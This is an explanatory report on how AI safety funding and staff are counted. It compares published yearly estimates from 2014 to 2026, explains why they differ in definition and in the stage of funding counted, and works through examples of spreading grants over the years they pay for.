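# Estimating AI safety funding and headcount over time

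## What is counted as AI safety money and staff

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers run experiments on AI models, for instance to find out whether a model will deceive its users. Others draft standards or advise governments. Donors, governments, AI companies and universities pay for this work, but no statistical office adds up what they spend or how many people they employ. The existing totals come from volunteers, grantmakers, journalists and academics, who use different definitions.

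Mostly people want the count in order to see whether safety work keeps pace with AI. That is a demanding test, because AI research grows so quickly. Going by the conference totals in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of what published research treats as safety, four large machine-learning conferences accepted 5,279 papers between them in 2020 and 15,501 in 2025, which is growth of about 24% a year. A safety field that doubled over those five years would probably feel like a boom to anyone inside it, and it would still have shrunk as a share of AI research. (Paper counts are a crude gauge, since a conference can also grow by lowering its bar.)

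The count might also show whether attention lasts after a shock. If an AI system caused a serious accident, donors and ministers might respond with money that was gone five years later. Public-health specialists call this pattern panic and neglect. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), a journal editorial, describes how countries ramp up their efforts during an outbreak and withdraw resources "once the immediate threat subsides". *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, attributes the neglect to complacency, which sets in as the last outbreak fades from memory. A yearly series for AI safety could reveal the same pattern, provided that its rises and falls reflected changes in funding and not the way someone compiled it.

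### Narrow and broad AI safety

Narrow AI safety is work by people or organisations that say they aim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, such as the risk that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Broad AI safety also includes work done for other reasons on robustness (keeping a system reliable when inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail), interpretability (finding out how a model produces its outputs), fairness, security and responsible AI.

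Training a chatbot on human ratings can improve both its safety and its commercial value. People compare pairs of the chatbot's answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. The resulting chatbot can be better at refusing requests for dangerous help, and it also follows instructions better, which is what customers pay for. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) makes the general point that research into safe AI development can leave a system both safer and more capable.

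Under the narrow definition, whether work on human ratings counts depends on what people say they are trying to do, regardless of their method. The total includes the salaries of non-profit staff who study human ratings because they fear losing control of future AI, but excludes those of a company's product team that runs the same procedure to please its customers. Under the broad definition, the product team's work could also count, at least the part that makes the chatbot safer, and someone has to decide how large that part is.

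The narrow definition is easier to apply. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early estimate written for the effective altruism community, whose donors and members have long backed AI safety, included only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer-science research on verification and control, even though some of that might turn out to matter, because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to obtain. The boundary therefore reflected what data were available as well as a view about what AI safety is. Because the definition relies on how organisations describe themselves, an organisation can in principle enter or leave the count by rewriting its mission statement.

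Some researchers reject limiting AI safety to catastrophic risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this narrow view the "Catastrophic Conception". It grants that the view is as old as the phrase "AI safety", but argues that the best account of the field draws no sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. It notes that even Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents and misuse in general before adding that the field is especially concerned with existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) bases its case on the research literature, which includes papers on containing a hostile superintelligence and papers on coping with noisy data. Much of the work on problems like noisy data resembles ordinary reliability engineering in aviation or nuclear power.

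These are decent arguments about what the field should be, but they are less helpful for building a time series. Every company that sells AI needs its products to be reliable and secure, so spending under a broad definition will tend to rise with the AI industry whether or not anyone is worried about catastrophe. A narrow series is more sensitive to that worry, but it misses useful work.

The choice of definition changes the totals a great deal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers into 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. A compiler who counts every paper on safety gets 3,483. One who also counts fairness and the rest of AI ethics gets all 6,442, almost twice as many. Even the smaller figure includes work that would fail the narrow test.

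### One grant, four yearly figures

Money raises a separate difficulty, which is that a single grant has several dates. Take an invented foundation and an invented laboratory.

In November 2026 the foundation announces a pledge of $30 million for AI safety research, without naming a recipient. *Transaction Type*, part of the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) standard for publishing aid data, describes a pledge as "indicative, non-binding", so the foundation can still change its mind. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* includes a real statement that is close to a pledge. In it, staff of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving expect to move around $1 billion of their main donor's money into AI grants in 2026.

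In February 2027 the foundation's board approves a three-year, $30 million grant to the laboratory. The grant is now a commitment, meaning a firm written obligation, and the usual practice is to record the full amount on the day of approval. Under the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, foreign aid donors record most country-to-country commitments at their full value, however long the payments will take. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) also reports its giving in commitments. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

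The foundation then pays the laboratory $10 million each spring from 2027 to 2029. These payments are disbursements. The laboratory, meanwhile, has to find people before it can pay them. It spends $4 million in the first year, speeds up, and still has $6 million left to use in 2030. What it spends on salaries, computers and rent in a given year is its expenditure. In millions of dollars, the grant looks like this:

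| Year | Pledge | Commitment | Disbursement | Expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The amount AI safety received from this grant in 2027 is $30 million, $10 million or $4 million, depending on which column is used. The columns can also move in opposite directions. In 2028, commitments fall from $30 million to zero while the laboratory's spending more than doubles. Adding the pledge to the commitment counts the same $30 million twice, which is an easy mistake to make when the two figures come from press releases a few months apart.

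For spotting a boom or a decline, the delay between columns matters most. The OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022) warns that growth in aid allocations shows up in disbursements only after a few years. Declines also show up late. If the invented foundation stops making AI safety grants in 2028, the laboratory's spending keeps rising through 2029 and doesn't fall until 2030.

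Funders use the word "commitment" for different things, so it doesn't reliably show which column a figure belongs in. The OECD found that some governments use it for political pledges. Canada uses it for a project's active budget, and Australia mostly uses it for planned payments over several years. Norway told the OECD that people measuring what donors actually do should use disbursements. For AI safety, expenditure is arguably better still, because it tracks the work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* tried to count money when the work was done, but for one large set of research grants it had to assume a spending schedule, with a lag because money takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy.

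Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another, can also inflate estimates, because the same money is counted twice if both funders' totals are included. The 2017 estimate faced this problem with the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC). Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy supplied the money, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that makes grants) passed it on, and the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted the money once, under the Oxford institute, but its author acknowledged that other double counting might remain. Better-resourced trackers also have this problem. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) leaves flows between funders in its pandemic-research database unless an award lists its co-funders or the original source of the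 money.

### Counting people, and keeping the count consistent

Staff counts usually use full-time equivalents (FTE). UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which takes its definition from the international manual for research statistics, calculates FTE by dividing the hours someone actually spends on research in a period by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. Ten engineers who each spend one day a week on safety therefore count as 2 FTE, but as ten people in a headcount. People who work part-time on AI safety are often full-time employees who spend the rest of their week on other work, and outsiders can't see how they divide their time.

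Past years are harder to estimate because few people were keeping records. Backcasting fills in those years from today's data. Suppose a compiler in 2025 finds 40 names on the website of a laboratory that opened in 2015, and enters 40 for every year since. If the laboratory began with three people, the series overstates its 2015 headcount by 37 and shows no growth over the following ten years. If it had 60 people in 2023 and then dismissed 20, the series does not show the cut. The second error is more serious here, because this kind of backcast cannot show a decline at any laboratory that is still open.

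A vintage is a dated version of an estimate, kept so that later revisions stay visible. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *What can ALFRED do for you?* (2026) gives the example of US employment in September 2017, a month with two hurricanes. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later releases showed a gain of as many as 38,000. An archive of vintages lets a reader see that the first release had the direction wrong. If a volunteer kept a list of AI safety organisations in a spreadsheet and overwrote the old figures, readers couldn't tell how much a first estimate usually changes.

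A series break is a jump caused by a change of definition, source or method. For example, if a headcount rises from 95 to 100 in a year, but its compiler also starts counting robustness laboratories with 10 staff, the new total is 110. Growth then appears to be 16%, although the original organisations grew by about 5%. DNB, the Dutch central bank, corrects breaks in its own statistics by scaling up the earlier figures in proportion. Here, that would raise last year's figure from 95 to 104.5 and give growth of about 5%. This method requires a record of the size of the break and assumes that the newly included laboratories had been growing at the same rate as the original organisations. That assumption may well be false in a field whose parts grow at different speeds.

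### Where the money and people are

AI safety money and staff are spread across philanthropy, government, universities and companies. Their records differ so much in quality that the differences affect every total.

Philanthropic funding is the easiest to track because several of the large funders publish lists of grants with the recipient, amount and date. These lists are incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, uses only public grants for its Coefficient Giving figures, and its compiler does not know the total for non-public ones.

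Governments publish budgets that legislatures vote on, so the records are official and often go back decades. But a budget line named "AI safety" is rare. The work is more often funded from the broader budget of a research council or standards agency, and outsiders have to estimate what share of that budget goes to AI safety.

Universities publish very little about how much they spend on each research topic. Part of their AI safety money comes from foundations and governments that already list it, so counting it again as university spending can inflate the total. Another part is ordinary salary. If a professor spends a third of the year on interpretability, the work may produce papers, but that share of the salary won't appear in any list of AI safety grants.

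Companies disclose the least about their safety spending and staff. Outsiders can count publications, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* did with 80 papers, but this misses unpublished work and reveals little about cost. Official surveys may not fill the gap, since UNESCO notes that some countries' research statistics do not cover business.

This unevenness can create false trends when people change employers. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* describes several key researchers who left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI around 2016. It estimates that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold, with a possibly much smaller effect on the work. A total that included companies would have risen sharply, while one based on public grants would have missed the new salaries and could even have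 fallen if the non-profits did not replace the people they lost.

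## Published estimates of total spending since 2014

The yearly totals begin with *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, published in February 2017. The review, which also described researchers leaving for DeepMind and OpenAI, estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that does technical research. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

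### Expenditure from 2014 to 2017

The author started with the organisations doing the work, regardless of who funded them. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, the author counted a share of the budget based on their mix of projects. Estimating university grants and company salaries required bolder assumptions.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded a round of research grants in 2015. The author applied the same spending schedule to every grant: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. A $1 million grant adds $370,000 to the 2016 total. The schedule has a large effect on the yearly totals because Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, about three times the review's total for all AI safety spending that year. If the author had counted grants when they were committed, and even half of Musk's gift had gone out as grants in 2015, the series would show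 spending falling in 2016 instead of doubling.

To estimate company spending, the author asked researchers inside and outside the companies how much time individuals spent on safety, then assumed a cost of $300,000 a year for each full-time equivalent, including overheads and computing. Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, costing $0.9 million to $1.2 million over a full year. Most had only just arrived, so they added little to the 2016 total. Even if DeepMind hired nobody else, their first full year would account for perhaps a fifth of the rise forecast for 2017.

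The author called the forecast "a very loose guess". It left out FLI's next round of grants, and the author had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. Stephen McAleese, who later compiled his own total, quotes the 2017 figure as about $9 million, although the forecast's breakdown adds up to $10.5 million. Part of the discrepancy may come from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The author assumed that it would spend $1 million in 2017, but used that assumption only in the breakdown. Without it, the forecast would be $9.5 million, which is still higher than McAleese's figure. Using $9 million instead of $10.5 million in a series would reduce the growth shown for 2017 from 60% to 37%.

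The review also raised the possibility of a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants supporting FLI's researchers and the Future of Humanity Institute would run out. A yearly series should show a drop like this, but the next estimate used a method that could not have shown it.

### Donor money in 2019 and 2020

*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives $40 million for AI risk in 2019, about 10% of the $416 million that effective altruist donors gave to all causes. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Open Philanthropy makes grants at irregular intervals, and they often last three years or more, so the author averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019. The author guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to the effective altruism movement itself,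 and relied on impressions to divide this among causes.

Averaging gives a better idea of a typical year, but it hides sudden drops in funding. Grants of $40 million in each of three years have the same average as grants of $60 million, $10 million and $50 million.

The $10.5 million and $40 million estimates measure different things, so they don't show that spending almost quadrupled in two years. The 2017 review added up what organisations spent, including company salaries. 80,000 Hours added up what donors approved, counting only those who gave "under the banner of effective altruism", which excludes company safety teams.

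The same article also gives a larger figure, $83 million, which is easy to cite by mistake. It is the sum of the $40 million in grants and $43 million of labour, which the author calculated by valuing the work of 430 highly engaged people working on AI at $100,000 each. Grants presumably pay some of those people, in which case the total counts some resources twice. The author also thought the $100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

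Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimates that around $50 million was spent in 2020 on work on the worst risks from AI. In a footnote, however, Hilton reasons that even if the world spent only $1 billion on advancing AI, that would be around 100 times what it spent on reducing the risks, which implies around $10 million. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a range of $10 million to $50 million for the same year, so Hilton's two figures may be the ends of that range.

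### A count and a projection for 2024

McAleese's total is the most detailed of the earlier ones. He worked from funders' grant databases and, in January 2025, estimated 2024 spending at $111.2 million. Before the year's data were available, a reader of his work had projected $189 million for 2024. The two estimates break down as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Source of money | Reader's projection | McAleese's count |
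|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 20 | 13.2 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI's one-off "fast grants" | – | 9.9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | – | 3 |
| Manifund | – | 1.5 |
| AI companies' own safety teams | 30 | – |
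| UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | – |
| Other | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** |

Differences in scope account for $50 million of the $78 million gap. The reader counted company teams and the British taskforce, while McAleese estimated company spending separately and left it out of this total. The largest remaining miss is the estimate for FLI, which had received a huge gift of cryptocurrency. The reader supposed that FLI could realise $300 million of it and give that away over ten years. McAleese found about $5 million for 2024, a figure inferred from the grant programmes FLI announced.

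McAleese used a narrow definition and tried to count only the relevant part of each fund. For example, he included $13.2 million of the $19.86 million he found for SFF. The National Science Foundation row is an exception, because the programme covers robustness and interpretability more generally. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that programme's $20 million budget, so a little of the money may appear in two rows.

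McAleese's series counts grants when they are committed rather than when the money is spent, which distorts some of the earlier years. Counting an $11 million, five-year grant to a research centre at Berkeley this way overstates spending in 2021 and understates it in the following four years. The 2022 figure includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, whose backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, so some grantees may never have received their money. McAleese left out the cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021, worth $665 million at the time. Counting it on arrival would have greatly increased the 2021 total, though very little of the money had reached any researcher.

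Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much higher figure for 2024. It puts climate philanthropy at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million, or between four and seven times McAleese's count. As the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving knows about grants that never appear in a public database, and "safety and security" may cover more than McAleese included. But it published no breakdown, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from missing grants and how much from a wider definition.

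### The funder bulletin for 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform where donors fund public project proposals, publishes the *AI safety funder bulletin* and revises it through the year. The 1 November 2026 version lists 13 funders, with what each gave in 2025 and what the compiler expects it to give in 2026. It has no total row, but the 2025 figures add up to $566 million and the 2026 figures to $1.85 billion. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

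| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Expectation stated by its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of its planned giving |
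| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund) | – | 100 | Target for the end of the year |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from a finished round |
| Lightcone Commons (shared grant rounds) | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences (science foundation) | 10 | 20 | Compiler's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Various |
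| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 column consists mostly of commitments, but some rows are rounded guesses, and Coefficient's published figures for that year conflict. The 2026 column combines money at different stages. SFF's row is money that its funders have more or less agreed to give, while Macroscopic's is an upper limit. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, but it had not published a list of recipients by November. According to reporting by the magazine *Inside Philanthropy*, cited in the bulletin's notes, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all causes by late September and paid out nearly $200 million.

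Some rows also appear to include a funder's giving to other causes, although the compiler set out to count only AI safety. Macroscopic's ceiling covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classifies the fund's 89 recommended organisations based on their websites, finds that 86% of the money went to AI. Counting only that share would reduce SFF's 2025 row from $35 million to about $30 million.

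The compiler warns that some money appears in more than one row, though not enough to change the overall picture, which seems right. In 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of grants through Manifund, which has its own row. In 2026 BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants, may be passing on some of the $25.6 million Coefficient awarded it in 2025. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is also putting $29 million into SFF's round and planned to give about $5 million to Lightcone's. The 2026 total would fall by less than $50 million, or under 3%, even if all of Moskovitz's money for those rounds, all of BlueDot's grants and all of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving through Manifund were duplicates.

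The 2026 column's reliance on two round numbers is more worrying, because the figures for Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation make up two-thirds of it. If Coefficient only repeated its 2025 giving and the OpenAI Foundation gave $130 million, the column would still add up to about $1.14 billion, twice the sum for 2025. A rise in commitments in 2026 therefore looks likely, even if a tripling does not. The rise also comes largely from established funders. In the July version of the bulletin, the compiler remarked that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

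The July version also shows how quickly the expectations change. Longview's website listed $89 million of giving to date at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The compiler doubled the increase to get about $350 million for the year, but had lowered the entry to $200 million by November. Over the same months, SFF's expected giving rose from $20–40 million to $64 million. The compiler edits the bulletin in place, so neither change is visible in the latest version.

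### Other figures for 2025, and a newer database

Other estimates for 2025 are lower. *About me and Manifund*, a page by the platform's founder, gives a range of $100 million to $500 million for all AI safety spending. The total from Manifund's own bulletin exceeds that range even without company and government money. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses $220 million for what he calls strict AI safety. This is the baseline for a scenario model in which OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to give away much more of their wealth, and annual funding available for the field reaches $6.84 billion in 2028. Chuzeville describes that as 31 times the 2025 level, but it is 12 times the bulletin's $566 million.

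The newest estimate is a cumulative total from Trace, a database of grants going back to 2003 that Manifund released in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reports $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from over 700 funders. Trace draws on far more than McAleese's handful of grant databases. Its sources include the tax returns of American non-profits and disclosures by recipients. It can in principle produce a figure for every year, but Manifund relies mostly on AI to label each grant's cause, and enters its own guesses for funders that don't report. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million in the database, and most of the rest is a lump estimate. Yearly sums from Trace would include these guesses, and would also be affected by any differences in how funders, recipients and tax returns date the same grant.

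### Why the totals do not join into one line

| Estimate | Year | $ million | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | 2014 | 1.75 | Narrow; includes company researchers | Expenditure, partly modelled |
| Same | 2015 | 3.28 | Same | Same |
| Same | 2016 | 6.56 | Same | Same |
| Same | 2017 | 10.5 | Same | Forecast expenditure |
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | 40 | Effective altruist donors | Commitments, averaged over three years, plus a guess |
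| Hilton | 2020 | 50 | Narrow | Described only as spending |
| Reader's projection | 2024 | 189 | Donors, companies and one UK government body | Mixed, projected in advance |
| McAleese | 2024 | 111.2 | Mostly narrow; major funds and one US government programme | Commitments |
| Coefficient Giving (implied) | 2024 | 450–750 | Philanthropy for AI safety and security | Described only as funding |
| *About me and Manifund* | 2025 | 100–500 | All AI safety spending | Described only as spending |
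| Chuzeville | 2025 | 220 | "Strict" AI safety philanthropy | Described only as funding |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* (sum of rows) | 2025 | 566 | Listed funders; some rows include other causes | Mostly commitments |
| Same | 2026 | 1,852 | Same | Plans, targets and commitments |

Resources for AI safety have certainly grown since 2014. Even Chuzeville's $220 million for 2025 is more than 100 times the 2014 figure, and no plausible change of definition could explain a difference that large. Changes over shorter periods are much less certain. Comparing McAleese's $111.2 million with the bulletin's $566 million gives a fivefold rise in a single year, but starting instead from Coefficient's implied range for 2024 gives anything from a 25% fall to a 26% rise.

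Some of that fivefold rise comes from funders that were counted only in later years. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so its giving grew by at least about $30 million. But McAleese's table has no row for Longview, so combining the two sources would count the whole $60 million as new money.

Joining McAleese's count to the bulletin's figures makes SFF's funding appear to rise from $13.2 million to $35 million. SFF's own chart, which the bulletin also cites, shows a fall of about 15%, from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025. McAleese excluded grants to other causes, which explains part of the difference, but his figure for all of SFF's 2024 grants was still only $19.86 million, less than half the amount in the chart.

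False declines are just as easy to produce. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the grant databases of several effective altruist funders, covering all causes, and initially concluded that giving had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out that two large fundraisers, Longview and Founders Pledge, were missing, and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The author added estimates for the missing money and withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining, but the corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 were no longer comparable with those for earlier years.

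## Turning grant records into yearly spending

McAleese's total for 2024 and the funder bulletin's rows for 2025 both began as lists of grants, and neither compiler did much more than add them up. Turning a list of grants into yearly spending takes five steps: collect the grants, classify them, remove money that one funder passed to another, spread each grant over the years it pays for, and adjust for inflation.

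### From a list to a series

Even collecting grant records involves choices. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individuals. In its report on the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues list $13.0 million in recommended funding and $12.16 million paid out. Grantees accounting for $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so anyone who added up the published reports could miss more than a tenth of the money. Because the period is longer than a year, a compiler who wants a figure for 2022 has to check the dates of individual grants or assume an even pace of spending.

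Amounts can also change after a grant is recorded. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, which copies the funder's text, shows a two-year grant of $2,468,511 from August 2024. The funder changed the amount in February 2025, a month after McAleese did his count. Sources can also give different amounts for the same recipient. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says Redwood Research, a technical safety research non-profit, is running on a $36 million grant, while Coefficient Giving describes more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. These could be two grants, or the yearly amount and the full amount of one grant. If it is one grant, entering both amounts overstates it by about half.

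The compiler then decides which grants count. Funders' own headings are only a partial guide. In February 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, listed $775,000 for a Berkeley laboratory under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A month earlier, it had listed $1 million for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme in AI safety, under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a search by the AI heading would miss that grant.

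Transfers between funders need even more judgement, because only some of the money is regranted. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, when the fund granted $6.67 million, so adding the two funders' totals could count $3.1 million twice. In January 2025, Good Ventures gave EA Funds, which houses the Long-Term Future Fund, $602,000 for operating expenses. That money won't reappear in EA Funds' list of grants, so it should stay in the total.

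A $15.16 million grant to Longview Philanthropy in October 2024 is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy listed it as "general support", which could cover Longview's staff, its grants to others, or both. It makes sense to subtract only the part that Longview passed on, and only if the list includes Longview's grants. Subtracting any other part would leave that money out of the total.

What remains can be spread over time. Spending in year t is

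Sₜ = Σᵢ (Aᵢ × wᵢₜ) − Rₜ

where Aᵢ is the part of grant i that counts as AI safety, wᵢₜ is the share of it that falls in year t, and Rₜ is the money in that year's sum that went from one funder to another. The shares of each grant add up to 1, so spreading moves money between years without creating any. Dividing Sₜ by a price index puts every year in the same prices.

### The Epoch AI grant, worked through

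Coefficient's three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI shows how much yearly totals depend on the share of a grant assigned to each year. The announcement gives no start date or payment schedule, so anyone compiling the totals has to assume both. If the grant runs from October 2026 through September 2029 and Epoch spends it evenly, 2026 gets 3/36 of the money, or $5.7 million; 2027 and 2028 each get 12/36, or $22.7 million; and 2029 gets 9/36, or $17 million. Epoch does research and makes no grants that would appear elsewhere in the list, so no regranted money has to be subtracted.

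Other assumptions give other years, in millions of dollars:

| Treatment of the grant | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount on approval | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spending from October 2026 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.0 |
| Even spending from January 2027 | 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Rising spending from January 2027 (20%, 35%, 45%) | 0 | 13.6 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| Even spending from January 2027, in 2026 prices | 0 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 |

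Epoch probably won't spend the grant evenly, because it is roughly tripling its capacity and can't hire everyone on the first day. The rising schedule is also a guess, but it seems to fit a growing organisation better than the simpler assumption of even spending. The two schedules that start in January 2027 differ by $9 million for that year, which is a lot for one grant but much smaller than the error from recording all $68 million in 2026.

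Coefficient gave Epoch an average of less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years, and the new grant is more than double that four-year total. Spreading the grant over its term shows support for Epoch rising to an average of about $23 million a year and staying near that level until 2029. Counting the full amount in the year it was committed shows support rising to $68 million and then falling to zero the next year, even though Epoch has lost no funding.

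The last row of the table adjusts for an assumed 3% annual inflation, which reduces the grant to about $64 million in 2026 prices. A correction of this size hardly matters when a field's spending doubles in a year, but spending that stayed at the same dollar amount for five years would buy about 14% less at the end.

Consumer prices may also be the wrong measure. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for competitive salaries for top talent. If pay in AI safety rises by a fifth, an organisation must spend a fifth more on salaries to employ the same people, and a series adjusted only for consumer prices will show most of that increase as growth.

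### Two figures for one funder in 2024

None of these steps can make up for an incomplete list of grants. Using the public database, McAleese estimated 2024 funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, at $63.6 million. The organisation itself reports committing $168 million that year across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into a field through training courses, fellowships, career advice and conferences). The $104 million gap is almost as large as McAleese's total for all funders.

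Much of the difference probably comes from scope. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety alone at $46 million in 2024. A year earlier, Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) put it at roughly $50 million. On either figure, about $120 million of the $168 million went to something other than technical research. McAleese's $63.6 million is larger than both technical figures, so he must have also counted other work, presumably on policy.

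The database lists some AI safety fieldbuilding grants under a heading other than AI. One page from around October 2024 lists 25 grants. Six, worth $2.6 million, are under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and seven, worth $26.3 million, are under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Most of the $26.3 million is the Longview grant and $6.6 million for 80,000 Hours, and neither organisation worked only on AI. The other five grants went mainly to student groups and fellowships in AI safety. Open Philanthropy also filed a $3.38 million grant to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, under capacity building. If McAleese searched only by the AI heading, he missed all of these capacity building grants.

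Capacity-building grants belong in a narrow count, at least in part. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe three kinds of work: making the abilities and risks of AI systems more visible, designing safeguards, and building the field's capacity. All three address catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A training programme that exists to produce researchers on those risks therefore fits a narrow count as well as the research does.

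Another cause is the delay between making a grant and listing it. Coefficient usually lists a grant within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* also mentions backlogs. McAleese did his count in January 2025, so he probably missed grants from late 2024. A few months earlier, with two months of 2024 left, a tally of that year's technical grants in the database came to $28 million. A member of the funder's staff replied that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The full-year figure was $46 million, though some of the difference comes from grants made in November and December.

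The database omits some grants. Berger wrote that it generally left out those advised for donors other than Good Ventures, and that it gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. Other donors supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024. The same share of $168 million would be $25 million, but the 15% covers every cause, and much of it may come from a new fund against lead poisoning, which raised $104 million from several donors.

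Coefficient Giving also withholds a few grants to protect recipients' safety or privacy, or because publicity would help their opponents. One of its examples is work on contentious political issues, which could well include AI policy. It says it publishes the vast majority of its grants, but this refers to the number of grants, so a few large unpublished ones could still affect spending estimates.

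The database is known to cover less than the funder's own figure does, to run late, and to omit some money, but it is unclear how much of the $104 million each of these causes explains. The figures for 2025 hint at an answer, because in that year the grant total is larger than the funder's figure. The bulletin's compiler added the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for other work on global catastrophic risks, and got $409 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million. The second fund includes the capacity-building programme and some work unrelated to AI, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*.

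If hidden grants were the main problem, the public count should also have fallen short in 2025. Scope is therefore the most likely main cause of the 2024 gap, followed by publication delays. The comparison is imperfect because the compiler had at least six more months of hindsight than McAleese, and Coefficient changed how it publishes grants in mid-2025.

Someone could settle most of this in an afternoon. Repeating McAleese's search on today's listings would show how much of the gap came from late publication. Adding the 2024 capacity-building grants would show how much came from differences in scope. The rest would be withheld grants and other donors' money.

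### What the funder's figure does to the trend

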